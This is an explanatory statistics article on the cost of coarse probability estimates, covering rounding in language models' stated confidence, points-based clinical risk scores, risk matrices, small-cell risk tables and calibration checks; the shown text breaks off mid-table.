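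The check needs all four counts to be reasonably safe. A system that only gives 4.9817%, 12.3704% or 30.0291% uses no multiples of five, but it has only three distinct values. A model that gives 95% nine times out of ten and spreads the rest evenly over 30 other values has 31 distinct values, but an entropy of only about 1 bit.

A low count may simply reflect limited inputs. A questionnaire with five yes-or-no questions has only 32 possible sets of answers, so a system that uses only those answers can give at most 32 different risks. If the inputs are more detailed, the buyer can take some of the cases, change one fact that ought to matter, such as the size of an applicant's debts, and see how often the stated risk stays exactly the same.

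### How few values language models write

Dai and Wang counted the values that six models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and Alibaba use to state their confidence. The models answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, 1,319 mathematics problems and 817 questions that invite a common misconception. After each answer they gave a whole number from 0 ("no confidence") to 100 ("absolute certainty").

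| Model | Distinct values | Share of three commonest | Multiples of five | Commonest value (share) | Right when stating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28 | 78% | 89% | 90 (36%) | 79% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 24 | 82% | 90% | 90 (39%) | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21 | 85% | 94% | 95 (42%) | 85% |
| Qwen3-235B | 19 | 89% | 92% | 95 (51%) | 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 | 92% | 97% | 100 (68%) | 79% |
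| Qwen3-30B | 15 | 90% | 95% | 100 (56%) | 71% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100% confidence on two thirds of the questions and got about a fifth of those wrong. It was right on 78% of all the questions, so a user who saw "100" learned almost nothing beyond Gemini's average accuracy.

That result is hard to reconcile with the AUROC of 0.79 that Dai and Wang report for Gemini. If two thirds of the answers share the top value, and those answers are hardly more often right than the others, the AUROC can't be much above 0.6. The paper's entropies don't match its table either. It gives Gemini 0.95 bits, but the shares in the table imply at least 1.37. I would therefore not rely on the paper's more elaborate statistics, but the counts are simple, and two other groups found much the same.

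Beyazit, Navaneet and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Fine-Grained Operating Points for Black-Box LLMs*, asked three models for the probability of a "yes" in about 42,000 cases from 11 tasks, which ranged from judging film reviews to detecting heart disease. Claude 3.0 Sonnet used 16 distinct values, DeepSeek R1 Distill-Qwen-32B used 21 and Amazon Nova Pro used 23. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* found only 8 to 12 values per task for Qwen3-32B, and on one task more than half of the answers were exactly 95%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimates were just as coarse. Letting the two models reason before answering barely helped, as their five most common values still covered about 90% of the answers.

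Beyazit and colleagues suspect that models learn rounding bias from people, who like round numbers and wrote most of the training text. Their breakdown by digit fits this. In probabilities such as 0.85, the first decimal took every value from 0 to 9, but the last digit was nearly always 0 or 5, so most of the information is in the first decimal.

The models favored multiples of five even on scales that gave them no reason to. When Dai and Wang asked for a number from 3 to 38, the six models chose multiples of five 58% to 68% of the time, though only about a fifth of the whole numbers in that range are multiples of five. Qwen3-30B gave numbers well outside the range in 21% of its answers. On a scale from 60 to 100, where 60 meant no confidence, the models' answers clustered near the top.

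These models are from different generations, and Claude 3.0 Sonnet in particular is old. A newer model may write a wider range of numbers, and a few hundred outputs are enough to check this.

### Whether a shorter scale helps

If a model uses only about 20 of 101 values, it might do as well with a shorter scale. Dai and Wang tested five scales on the six models and a seventh, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They compared the scales by the M-ratio, which measures how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, relative to how well it does the task. A ratio of 1 means that no information is lost between the answer and the rating.

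| Scale | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average M-ratio | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

All seven models did best on the scale from 0 to 20, but the gain over 0 to 100 was small. For GPT-5.2 it was 0.03, and it stayed the same when Dai and Wang reworded the prompt or made the model's answers more random. One plausible reason is that a scale from 0 to 20 has 21 values, exactly as many as there are multiples of five from 0 to 100, so it removes few values that the models would have used.

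The shortest scales may have scored poorly partly because of how Dai and Wang computed the M-ratio. They counted ratings above 90% or 95% of the maximum as "high", and on the 0–5 and 0–10 scales only the top value passes either threshold. The experiment also covered only exam-style questions and included no instruction to reason about the confidence rating.

These ratings measured confidence in an answer rather than the chance of an event, which is a larger problem for anyone who needs risk estimates. If the 0 to 20 scale were used for the chance of an event, it would have no value between 0% and 5%, so it couldn't express the risk of a disease that affects one patient in a hundred.

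### What this does to a threshold

A model's token probabilities usually have no such gaps. In the experiments of Beyazit and colleagues, the Qwen model wrote 21 distinct probabilities, but its token probabilities for the same decisions took 41,671 distinct values, almost one for each case.

The difference matters when a user chooses a threshold. Suppose a bank wants to catch a certain share of fraudulent payments, called the recall. Lowering the threshold catches more fraud but also stops more honest customers. Beyazit and colleagues measured the smallest step by which a user can adjust the recall anywhere on its range. It was about 3 percentage points with the Qwen model's token probabilities, 22 with Qwen's written probabilities, and 45 with Claude's. With a 45-point step, a bank that catches too little fraud at 50% recall and stops too many honest customers at 95% might have no setting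 in between.

*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* gives an example in which Qwen3-32B labelled 872 film reviews as positive or negative. The user hands the least confident answers to a person and keeps the rest. With 23.6% of the reviews handed over, the remaining answers were 97.9% accurate. A user who required 98% had to go to the next threshold and hand over 39.7%, because the model had given no confidence value in between.

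Using more distinct values does not make a system's estimates more accurate. Beyazit and colleagues found that the Qwen model's written probabilities matched outcomes better than its token probabilities did at the low and high ends of the scale. Coarse values also make the expected calibration error less reliable, because that measure depends on how one groups the cases.

### Ways to get more values

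Trying to fix this by asking for finer numbers can backfire. Beyazit and colleagues gave the Qwen model three increasingly detailed prompts. In the least detailed, they told it to choose the relevant features of a case and a formula for combining them. In the next, they also asked for a precise numerical value for each feature, and in the most detailed, they had the model assign weights and work through the calculation.

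| Prompt | Distinct values | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Least detailed | 28 | 0.79 |
| More detailed | 89 | 0.75 |
| Most detailed | 179 | 0.66 |

The most detailed prompt produced six times as many values but cut the model's advantage over guessing (an AUROC of 0.5) by almost half. A formula the model makes up on the spot gives precise results, but its weights have no basis in data.

Milder requests had smaller effects, both good and bad. With a plain prompt, Claude 3.0 Sonnet used 15 different values and had an AUROC of 0.77. Asking for two decimal places raised the count to 41 and lowered the AUROC to 0.74. Asking for a rough value and then a small adjustment gave 45 values and an AUROC of 0.80. A supplier can easily try such prompts, but has to check the ranking each time, because it can get better or worse as the number of values rises.

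A more dependable remedy also uses the probabilities of the digits that the model didn't write. Suppose a model writes "95". For the first digit, it gave 9 a probability of 70%, 8 a probability of 20% and 7 a probability of 10%, so the average is 8.6. For the second digit, it gave 5 a probability of 80%, 0 a probability of 15% and 8 a probability of 5%, so the average is 4.4. The weighted confidence is 10 × 8.6 + 4.4 = 90.4. If the model also wrote "95" for another answer but gave those two digits higher probabilities, the weighted confidence might be 94.1.

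With this weighting, the user in the film-review example reached 98% accuracy by handing over 28.1% of the reviews instead of 39.7%. Across four tasks, the average AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, and the expected calibration error barely changed, from 0.235 to 0.234. The method therefore provides useful thresholds and a slightly better ranking, but it doesn't correct a model's overconfidence.

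The calculation is also approximate, because it uses the second-digit probabilities that apply after a 9, and these might differ after an 8. It works only if the model produces digits one at a time and the supplier reveals token probabilities, which many suppliers don't.

Where token probabilities are unavailable, the user can ask the same question several times at a higher randomness setting and average the answers. Beyazit and colleagues did this with 20 answers per film review from Claude 3.0 Sonnet, which costs 20 times as much as asking once. The number of distinct values rose from 11 to 238, and the AUROC rose from 0.981 to 0.989. The extra values carry some information, because a model whose answers range from 60% to 90% is in a different state from one that gives 75% every time.

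Beyazit and colleagues prefer to add random noise. Their simplest method raises each written probability by a random amount smaller than the gap to the next value in use. Two applicants at 10% might end up at 11.3% and 14.1%, still below everyone who started at 15%. This increased the number of distinct values from Claude 3.0 Sonnet from 15 to 39,294, and the AUROC was 0.77 before and after.

So the noise creates more thresholds without adding any information about risk. It amounts to choosing at random among cases with the same stated risk, which is reasonable for a fraud team that can review exactly 500 payments a day. It is a poor way to decide who gets a loan, because a second run could reverse the order of two applicants. The noisy numbers are also unsuitable for display, because the method only raises the estimates. If the next value above 10% were 15%, people at 10% would average about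 12.5%.

In a more elaborate version, a small neural network learns from past outcomes how to correct the written probabilities and how much noise to add. This version improved the predictions on a mixture of all 11 tasks. But when Beyazit and colleagues trained the network without noise, the predictions still improved and the number of values did not rise. The improvement therefore came from the outcomes, and a supplier who has outcomes can use them without adding noise.

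### What coarseness costs

A system loses accuracy when it rounds its estimates to a few values. For calibrated forecasts, rounding a chance *p* to *q* adds (*q* − *p*)² to the expected Brier score.

Now divide the scale into bins of width *w* and replace every forecast by the midpoint of its bin. If the forecasts spread evenly over the bin, the rounding error *d* takes every value from −*w*/2 to *w*/2 equally often. The average of its square is

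(1/*w*) ∫ *d*² d*d* = (1/*w*) × 2 × (*w*/2)³/3 = *w*²/12,

with the integral running from −*w*/2 to *w*/2. For bins of width 0.1 the extra loss is 0.0008, and for bins of width 0.5 it is 0.021.

Those figures mean little without a comparison. If chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a forecaster who knows each chance exactly has a Brier score of 0.167, and one who always says 50% has a score of 0.25. Knowing the chances can therefore improve the score by at most 0.083. Rounding to values spaced *w* apart loses a fraction *w*² of that improvement.

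| Equal bins | Width | Extra Brier loss | Share of the possible gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.0208 | 25% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.0093 | 11% |
| 7 | 0.14 | 0.0017 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.0008 | 1% |

By this measure, ten well-chosen values are almost as good as an unlimited number, and even two keep three quarters of the gain. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes a model that comes close to the two-value case. After training on how often its own repeated answers were right, the small model Gemma 3 4B stated either 5% or 95% on nearly all of 1,000 trivia questions. It was right on 22% of the questions where it said 5% and on 77% of those where it said 95%. Before the training, it had stated near-maximum confidence almost every time. The training raised its AUROC from 0.55 to 0.77, but also made its answers less accurate. The result is exploratory because the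 experiment as originally planned had failed.

The two values were informative but mis-scaled. The reported shares imply a Brier score of about 0.206 for the model. Replacing 5% with 22% and 95% with 77% would lower it to about 0.175. Gemini's "100" is a worse case, because those answers are right only 79% of the time. This adds 0.044 to the Brier score on those answers, about 50 times as much as rounding to ten bins adds, so mis-scaling does more harm than coarse rounding in systems like these.

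For small risks, though, *w*²/12 greatly understates the harm of coarseness. If half of the people with a stated risk of 5% really have a risk of 1% and the other half 9%, the extra Brier loss is only 0.04², or 0.0016. But a clinic that uses the stated risks to scan everyone at 8% or above would miss everyone in the 9% half.

The log loss is more sensitive than the Brier score to errors in small risks. Stating 5% for a true risk of 0.1% and stating 54.9% for a true risk of 50% both add 0.0024 to the expected Brier score, but the expected log loss rises by 0.046 in the first case and by 0.005 in the second. If a system rounds 0.1% down to zero, the Brier score hardly changes, but the log loss becomes infinite as soon as one such event happens.

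The formula also assumes that forecasts are spread evenly over each bin. In a screening programme, most people may have risks below 1%, and the 5% midpoint of a bin from 0% to 10% would be far too high for them. Bins of equal width in log-odds, or narrower bins near zero, suit such a programme better.

### Evidence from human forecasters

The formula describes calibrated forecasts, but real forecasters are not perfectly calibrated. If their finer distinctions are guesswork, rounding might not reduce accuracy. It might even improve it, because people tend to be overconfident and rounding pulls extreme forecasts towards the middle. Many intelligence analysts have defended vague language on such grounds. A leading textbook of intelligence studies includes the question of how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance, beyond greater conviction.

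In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested this on 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project. The project recruited people for forecasting tournaments that IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence community, began sponsoring in 2011. Participants gave numerical probabilities for events such as a North Korean nuclear test before a given date. Most such events have too few past cases to calculate a probability from, so the forecasts relied on judgment.

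Friedman and colleagues rounded the forecasts into bins that match how analysts usually express uncertainty, then compared their accuracy with that of the originals. Phrases such as "we judge" indicate little more than that something is likely, which amounts to two bins. Low, moderate and high confidence make three bins, and the official lists of terms from "remote" to "nearly certain" make seven.

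Coarser forecasts were consistently less accurate, even when they used the seven official categories. The result didn't depend on extreme forecasts, questions about the near future or a particular scoring rule. A broad range of forecasters, not just those with unusual education or skill with numbers, could make distinctions finer than the official terms allow.

Words can also mean different probabilities to the writer and the reader, a problem that rounding to a number doesn't have. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. Their written report to President Kennedy called it "a fair chance". The writer meant "not too good", but Kennedy took it to mean that the odds were good.

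Friedman and colleagues showed that when people chose numbers on a scale with 101 steps, the finer steps contained information. The extra digits in a machine's estimates are not necessarily as valuable. If a language model writes 95% for half of its answers, any such information it had is lost before anyone sees the number. A formula invented to satisfy a prompt can also produce fine steps that contain no information.

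Rounding can improve overconfident forecasts. With seven equal bins, the midpoint of the top bin is about 93%. Replacing Gemini's "100" with 93% would reduce the extra Brier loss on those answers from 0.044 to 0.019, and replacing it with 79% would remove the extra loss. When rounding improves a system's score, the likely reason is that its numbers are too extreme, and a correction fitted to outcomes will then help more than a coarser scale.

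## Checking risk tables for rounding and for cells with too few cases

A risk table lists a risk for each combination of characteristics, such as "male, 55 to 64, smoker". If the table rounds too much, people with different risks get the same number. Too many cells for the available data cause the opposite error, in which people with the same risk get different numbers.

The simplest way to make such a table is to sort past cases into the cells and divide the number of events in each cell by the number of people in it. A developer can also fit a model to all the cases and use it to estimate the risk for a typical member of each cell. *A guide to presenting clinical prediction models* (Bonnett, Snell and colleagues) describes this method for colour-coded charts whose colours mark clinically important levels of risk.

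It helps to ask the developer whether the percentages came from counting or from a model. A counted percentage depends only on the people in its own cell, while a model also uses data from people in other cells, so its percentage can be sensible even for a cell with very few people.

### Risks that disappear in rounding

Suppose a table has 50 rows of 100 people, and everyone's risk is 0.4%. Rounded to whole percentages, every row shows 0%. Someone who adds up the rows would expect no events, but the 5,000 people will have about 20.

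A reader can check for this by multiplying each printed risk by the number of people in its row, adding up the results and comparing the total with the number of events in the records. Here the total from the printed risks is 0 events, while the records would contain about 20.

Rounding to whole percentages can exaggerate or hide differences between risks. Risks of 0.4% and 0.6% become 0% and 1%, while risks of 0.6% and 1.4% both become 1%, although the second is more than twice the first.

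Adding another decimal place helps only if the extra digit contains information. Nobody can observe a rate of 0.4% among 100 people. If the developer had counted each row separately, about two thirds of the rows would show 0% and the rest 1% or more. The 0.4% has to come from a model or from pooling all 5,000 people. If neither is available, the developer can write "under 1%", which doesn't suggest that the risk is zero but also doesn't give the reader a number to add up.

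### Points scores

Some tables are coarse because the developer rounded the model itself. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) gives the example of CHADS₂, which estimates the risk of stroke. A patient gets one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and two points for an earlier stroke. The totals run from 0 to 6 and correspond to risks from 1.9% to 18.2%. The five yes-or-no answers can combine in 32 ways, but the score can give only seven different risk estimates.

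A panel of experts chose the points for CHADS₂. Other developers derive them from a fitted model, as Sullivan, Massaro and D'Agostino (2004), in *Presentation of multivariate data for clinical use*, did for the Framingham Heart Study, an American study of heart disease. Bonnett and colleagues describe the steps:

1. Divide age and other measurements into bands, take the midpoint of each band and choose a reference band that gets zero points.
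2. Multiply each band's distance from the reference band by the model's weight.
3. Decide how much weight equals one point, and round everything to whole points.
4. Use the model to compute a risk for each possible total.

Their own example models the risk of dying from primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease. One point corresponds to 15 years of age. The 35–45 band lies 20 years below the reference band, which gives −1.33 points, and the 45–55 band lies 10 years below it, which gives −0.67. Both round to −1. The table below applies their points and their full equation to three patients who differ only in age. All three have cirrhosis, blocked bile flow and an average level of the blood protein albumin, and take the trial drug.

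| Age | Points | One-year risk from points | One-year risk from full equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 7 | 36% | 32% |
| 54 | 7 | 36% | 43% |
| 55 | 8 | 46% | 44% |

The points system gives the first two patients the same risk, although they differ in age by 18 years. It adds ten percentage points for the one-year difference between the last two, where the equation adds less than one. Bonnett and colleagues report only the 55-year-old, for whom the two methods nearly agree. They tell developers to check that a points version predicts about as well as the full model. Patients near the edges of the bands are a good place to start.

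The same table lists a three-year risk of 1.000 for patients with 12 points, which would mean certain death. The one-year risk beside it implies a three-year risk of about 99.97%.

A cruder mistake is to base the points on odds ratios instead of their logarithms. If one factor doubles the odds and another quadruples them, together they multiply the odds by eight. Points of 2 and 4 add up to 6, so a patient with both factors would get the same risk as someone with a single factor that multiplies the odds by six. Points of 1 and 2, which are proportional to the logarithms, add up to 3, which correctly corresponds to multiplying the odds by eight.

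Simplifying a risk equation into a points sheet can change a patient's treatment. For a 45-year-old male smoker with a total cholesterol of 170, an HDL cholesterol of 38 and a systolic blood pressure of 125, the Framingham equation gives a ten-year risk of 7% for a heart attack or coronary death. The Framingham points sheet gives 12%. American cholesterol guidelines used a threshold of 10%, so the choice between the sheet and the equation could determine which treatment he was offered. When a computer is available, there is little reason to prefer the sheet. Narrower bands and smaller points would reduce the error in a paper sheet, but they would require more arithmetic and lead to more mistakes in it.

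### What rounded weights do to calibration

Ustun and Rudin compared three common ways of rounding a logistic regression. The first rounds each weight to the nearest whole number from −5 to 5. The second scales all the weights so that the largest becomes 5 or −5, then rounds them. The third and crudest replaces every weight with 1 or −1. They also tested their own method, RiskSLIM, which searches directly for the whole-number weights with the lowest log loss instead of rounding a finished model.

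The results below are for scores with at most five factors. One dataset records who earned over $50,000, and the other records who was arrested again after prison.

| Method | Income: calibration error | Income: AUROC | Rearrest: calibration error | Rearrest: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding | 10.5% | 0.787 | 7.3% | 0.555 |
| Rescaling, then rounding | 19.5% | 0.813 | 24.2% | 0.692 |
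| Weights of 1 or −1 | 25.4% | 0.814 | 21.8% | 0.698 |
| RiskSLIM | 2.6% | 0.854 | 2.4% | 0.699 |

For rearrest, weights of 1 or −1 ranked people practically as well as RiskSLIM did, but their stated risks were off by about 22 percentage points on average, compared with about 2 for RiskSLIM.

Plain rounding harms a risk table by deleting factors, because any weight between −0.5 and 0.5 becomes zero. In a telephone marketing dataset, it deleted every factor, so everyone got a risk of 11.9%. Because 11.3% of the people had the event, this useless score had the lowest calibration error of all the methods on the data used to build it.

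Rescaling causes a different error. If the developer multiplies all the weights by four and reads the total as log-odds, every log-odds is four times its correct value. A risk of 30% becomes 3%, and one of 70% becomes 97%. Dividing the total by four before converting it to a risk corrects this, and the procedure of Bonnett and colleagues in effect does so. Ustun and Rudin's comparison left this step out, so its figures for rescaling show the effect of skipping the step, not how points scores perform in general. Ustun and Rudin also tried fitting a new conversion from points to risks afterwards, which improved the calibration but couldn't restore deleted factors or correct scores in which a higher total went with a lower observed rate.

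RiskSLIM had the lowest calibration error on five of the six datasets, but it needs specialized optimization software. On a dataset of spam emails, it had not proved its solution optimal after 20 minutes, and its calibration error was 11.7%. *FasterRisk* (2022) describes a later method that returns a collection of good scores for the user to choose from.

### Risk matrices

Organizations often have no model and little data, so they use a risk matrix instead. This is a grid of likelihood categories against severity categories, and each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. The rating usually stands for expected harm, which is likelihood multiplied by severity.

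In 2008 the risk analyst Tony Cox argued that a risk matrix can give very different risks the same rating and can rank some pairs of risks in the wrong order. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells an example about two fuel leaks. One spills 10 pounds of fuel once a week. The other spills an ounce five times an hour, or 52.5 pounds a week. Under an American military standard, both arguably belong in the highest frequency category. But a one-ounce spill is classed as negligible, so the matrix rates the second leak medium and the first high, even though the second spills more than five times as much fuel. This happens because the top frequency category has no upper limit, so the matrix treats 840 spills a week the same as one.

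Cox also showed that a matrix can do worse than guessing. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains his proof, which uses scales from 0 to 1 for frequency and severity and splits each at 0.5. A hazard is rated low if it is in the lower half of both scales, and medium if it is in the upper half of one. The proof assumes that more severe hazards are rarer, with frequency always equal to 0.75 minus severity.

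A hazard with a severity of 0.6 then has a frequency of 0.15 and a risk of 0.09, and the matrix rates it medium. One with a severity of 0.4 has a frequency of 0.35 and a risk of 0.14, and the matrix rates it low. The matrix puts every pair of one medium and one low hazard in the wrong order, because all the low hazards have risks of at least 0.125 and all the medium ones have smaller risks. It therefore does worse on these pairs than a coin toss, which would order half of them correctly on average.

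The assumption is plausible. Vatanpour and colleagues expect severe hazards to be rarer in most places where people use matrices, because risk managers have worked to make them so. To see how much this matters in practice, they built a matrix for 12 infections that blood transfusions in Canada could transmit. The infections in the low cells had calculated risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range, but every infection rated medium had a higher calculated risk than every infection rated low. The matrix ranked hazards in the wrong order only when they added four hypothetical ones, generated from a curve fitted to the data. The severity figures were judgments, in powers of ten from 10 to 100,000, so the calculated risks are also rough.

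They conclude that organizations should keep using matrices but not rely on them alone to make decisions. Filling in a matrix gets staff to discuss what could go wrong, and often nobody knows the frequencies that a better method would need. Julian Talbot (2018), a practitioner who accepts that matrices have many limitations, finds them very effective for getting timely results in a workshop. Krisper would drop them and have experts estimate ranges for frequency and damage, which a computer then combines by simulation. This takes longer, and the result is only as good as the estimates, but it seems the better choice when the order of the risks matters a lot.

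If an organization keeps its matrix, logarithmic scales remove the worst errors. Suppose each step on either scale means ten times as much, and the rating depends on the sum of the two step numbers. A hazard whose sum is at least two higher than another's then never has the smaller expected harm. But the expected harm of two hazards in the same cell can still differ by a factor of up to 100.

AI developers face the same difficulty. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code for general-purpose AI has providers assess the probability and severity of every systemic risk they identify. There is little or no past data on rare and severe harms, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) suggests that developers may have to rely on expert judgment.

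*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one provider that scores hazards from 1 to 64 by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability. If each factor runs from 1 to 4, as the maximum suggests, only 16 of the 64 values can occur. A rare catastrophe that is hard to detect scores 1 × 4 × 4 = 16, the same as a frequent but trivial fault that is equally hard to detect. Krisper objects to all such products because the ratings only put things in order. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad.

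### Differences that chance invents

Dividing the same records into more cells makes a risk table look more informative but leaves fewer people in each cell. Suppose a developer divides the records of 10,000 people by five age bands, five blood pressure bands, five cholesterol bands, sex and smoking. That makes 500 cells, with 20 people in each if they spread evenly. Suppose also that none of these characteristics affects risk and everyone's true risk is 5%.

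The chance that a cell has no events is 0.95 to the power of 20, or 36%. The binomial formula gives the chances of the other counts, and multiplying by 500 gives the number of cells to expect:

| Events among 20 people | Printed risk | Expected number of cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 179 |
| 1 | 5.0% | 189 |
| 2 | 10.0% | 94 |
| 3 | 15.0% | 30 |
| 4 | 20.0% | 7 |
| 5 or more | 25.0% or more | 1 |

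By chance alone, about 179 cells show no risk and about 38 show a risk of 15% or more. An insurer who used this table would charge some people three times the average premium and others nothing, even though they all have the same risk.

Printing "15.0%" is more misleading than printing "15%" because the decimal suggests that the developer could tell 15.0% from 15.1%. In a cell of 20 people, a single event changes the figure by five percentage points, so the nearest possible values are 10.0% and 20.0%, and the digit after the decimal point is always zero.

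A quick way to check a whole table is to compare how much its percentages vary with how much they would vary by chance. If every cell has the same risk *p* and *n* people, the percentages should have a standard deviation of about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a 5% risk and 20 people per cell, that is √(0.05 × 0.95/20), or 4.9 percentage points. If the percentages in a real table with cells of this size vary by about that much, the table provides no evidence that the risks differ.

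### Repairs for small cells, and their costs

Most of the repairs change what the table shows for a small cell. The figures below apply them to two cells from the example.

| Repair | Cell with 0 events | Cell with 3 events | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print the count | 0 of 20 | 3 of 20 | Users must judge for themselves how far to trust it |
| Add a 95% interval | 0% to 17% | 3% to 38% | A crowded table with little guidance for decisions |
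| Merge 25 cells into one | About 5% | About 5% | Hides real differences inside the merged cell |
| Pull towards the average | 4% | 7% | Understates the risk of truly exceptional groups |
| Use a smooth model | About 5% | About 5% | Misses patterns that the model doesn't allow for |

Printing the count takes so little effort that a buyer should insist on it. Intervals are also easy to compute, but they can still mislead someone who searches a large table for its most striking cell. In the example, about eight of the 500 intervals would lie entirely above 5%, even though no cell's true risk is above 5%.

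Merging works well if the developer chooses the cells by their characteristics, such as neighbouring age bands. With 20 cells of 500 people each, about 95% of the printed risks would lie between 3% and 7%. But merging cells because their percentages look alike makes chance variation look like a real difference in risk. The 38 or so cells at 15% or more contain about 755 people and 123 events. Merging them would give a risk of 16%, about three times the true risk, with a misleadingly narrow interval from about 14% to 19%.

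Statisticians call pulling small cells towards the average **shrinkage**. The developer adds *m* imaginary people with the average risk to every cell:

shrunken risk = (events + *m* × average risk) ÷ (people + *m*).

With an average of 5% and *m* = 80, the estimate for the cell with three events is (3 + 4)/(20 + 80), or 7%. The estimate for the cell with none is 4/100, or 4%. For a cell with 300 events among 2,000 people, the estimate only falls from 15% to 14.6%, because the cell has enough data.

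The size of *m* should depend on how much the true risks differ. The developer takes the variance of the cell percentages and subtracts the part due to chance, *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, which leaves τ². Then *m* is roughly *p*(1 − *p*)/τ² − 1. For example, if the variance is 0.00296 and the part due to chance is 0.002375, τ² is 0.000585 and *m* is about 80. If nothing remains after the subtraction, as one would expect when all the risks are equal, *m* is infinite and every cell gets 5%.

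Shrinkage makes the table more accurate on average but can be unfair to a particular group. If the true risk in a cell of 20 people is 15%, the estimate will be about 7%, and a clinic that treats people at 8% or above would usually not treat them. When there is reason to expect a group to differ, such as patients with a rare mutation, it is better to shrink its estimate towards the average of similar patients, or to collect more data on the group.

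A smooth model avoids the problem by estimating fewer numbers. The 10,000 people have about 500 events, so the table has to estimate 500 risks from about one event each. A logistic regression on the same five characteristics estimates only five weights and a starting value from all 500 events. A buyer can ask for the model's risk beside each cell's own percentage. If the percentages jump up and down from one age band to the next while the model's risks rise steadily, the jumps are probably due to chance. But the model might be wrong. If a drug is dangerous only to smokers over 70, a model that adds up the effects of age and smoking will underestimate the risk for those smokers and overestimate it for other people. A large gap between the model's risk and the percentage in a cell with hundreds of people is therefore worth investigating.

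The most convincing check is to try the table on people whose data the developer didn't use. In the example, the 38 or so alarming cells would show about 5% on average the second time. The Brier score tells the same story for the whole table:

| Forecast | Brier score on the original data | Brier score on new people |
|---|---|---|
| Table with 500 cells | 0.0451 | 0.0499 |
| 5% for everyone | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |

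The table seems to beat a forecast of 5% for everyone on its own data, but it does worse than that forecast on new people. Shrinkage with *m* = 80 would lower its score on new people to 0.0476. Testing the table this way requires either waiting for new outcomes or holding back existing data. A developer who sets aside half of the 10,000 records for testing has only ten people per cell left to build the table.

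## Comparing stated probabilities with outcomes

Checking stated risks against outcomes requires new cases. The average stated risk matches the event rate almost automatically in the data that a developer used to build the model, so a match there is little evidence that the estimates will be accurate for future patients.

Suppose a hospital has software that estimates the risk that a patient with heart failure will return to hospital within a year of discharge. The hospital can check it in six steps:

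1. Write down what counts as a return, who records it and when the year starts, with a rule for patients who die or move away first.
2. Save every new patient's stated risk at discharge, exactly as the doctors see it.
3. Wait until the year has ended for all of them, then collect the outcomes.
4. Group patients with the same or similar stated risks, and work out the share of each group that returned.
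5. Plot these shares against the stated risks, with intervals.
6. Summarize the agreement in a few numbers, again with intervals.

The hospital should save the final risk estimate because testing the models that feed into it isn't enough. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) explains that the average of several calibrated models is generally not calibrated.

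Here are the results for 1,000 patients:

| Stated risk | Patients | Returned | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 120 | 20% | 17% to 23% |
| 50% | 300 | 150 | 50% | 44% to 56% |
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 70% | 60% to 78% |

The average stated risk is 30%, and 34% of the patients returned. If every stated risk were right, the number of returns would typically differ from 300 by about 12, so 340 is hard to explain by chance. The software understates risk on average, but it overstates the risk of the patients at 90%, which the averages don't show. A developer could also make the averages match by raising all the stated risks, without getting any of the three groups right.

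### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots the observed rate on the vertical axis against the stated risk on the horizontal axis. The diagonal from bottom left to top right marks perfect agreement. In the example, the point for 10% lies above the diagonal at 20%, the point for 50% lies on it, and the point for 90% lies below it at 70%. A line joining the three points is flatter than the diagonal, which is typical of estimates that are too extreme.

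Most diagrams also have bars along the bottom that show the number of cases at each stated risk. They matter here because the largest gap, at 90%, affects only 100 patients, while the smaller gap at 10% affects 600.

The plot can include two kinds of interval. Confidence intervals, like those in the table, surround the observed rates and show how large the error might be. Consistency bands surround the diagonal and show how far the points would stray by chance if the stated risks were right. With 600 patients at a true risk of 10%, the observed rate would fall between about 7.6% and 12.4% in 95% of samples. With 100 patients at 90%, it would fall between about 84% and 96%. The observed rates of 20% and 70% are far outside these bands. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) uses consistency bands by default because they show whether chance alone could explain the gaps. A hospital that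 already knows its software is miscalibrated will find the confidence intervals more useful.

### Splitting the Brier score

The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps in the diagram, ignoring their direction and weighting each by its share of the patients:

0.6 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.08.

A program that states the base rate of 34% for every patient has an ECE of 0, so by this measure it beats the hospital's software. The software does better on the Brier score, where lower is better, with 0.202 against 0.2244 for the constant program. The difference of 0.0224 has a 95% interval from about 0.008 to 0.037, so the software's advantage is probably real.

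A classic formula shows where the score comes from. Let *n* be the number of cases, and suppose the system gives the value *z*ⱼ to *n*ⱼ of them. Let *o*ⱼ be the observed rate among those cases and *b* the overall event rate. Then

Brier score = Σ (*n*ⱼ/*n*)(*o*ⱼ − *z*ⱼ)² − Σ (*n*ⱼ/*n*)(*o*ⱼ − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*).

The first sum is the **miscalibration**, the penalty for stating the wrong probability for each group. The second is the **resolution**, the reward for forming groups whose event rates differ. The last term is the variance of the outcomes, which depends only on how common the event is.

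| Stated risk | Miscalibration | Resolution |
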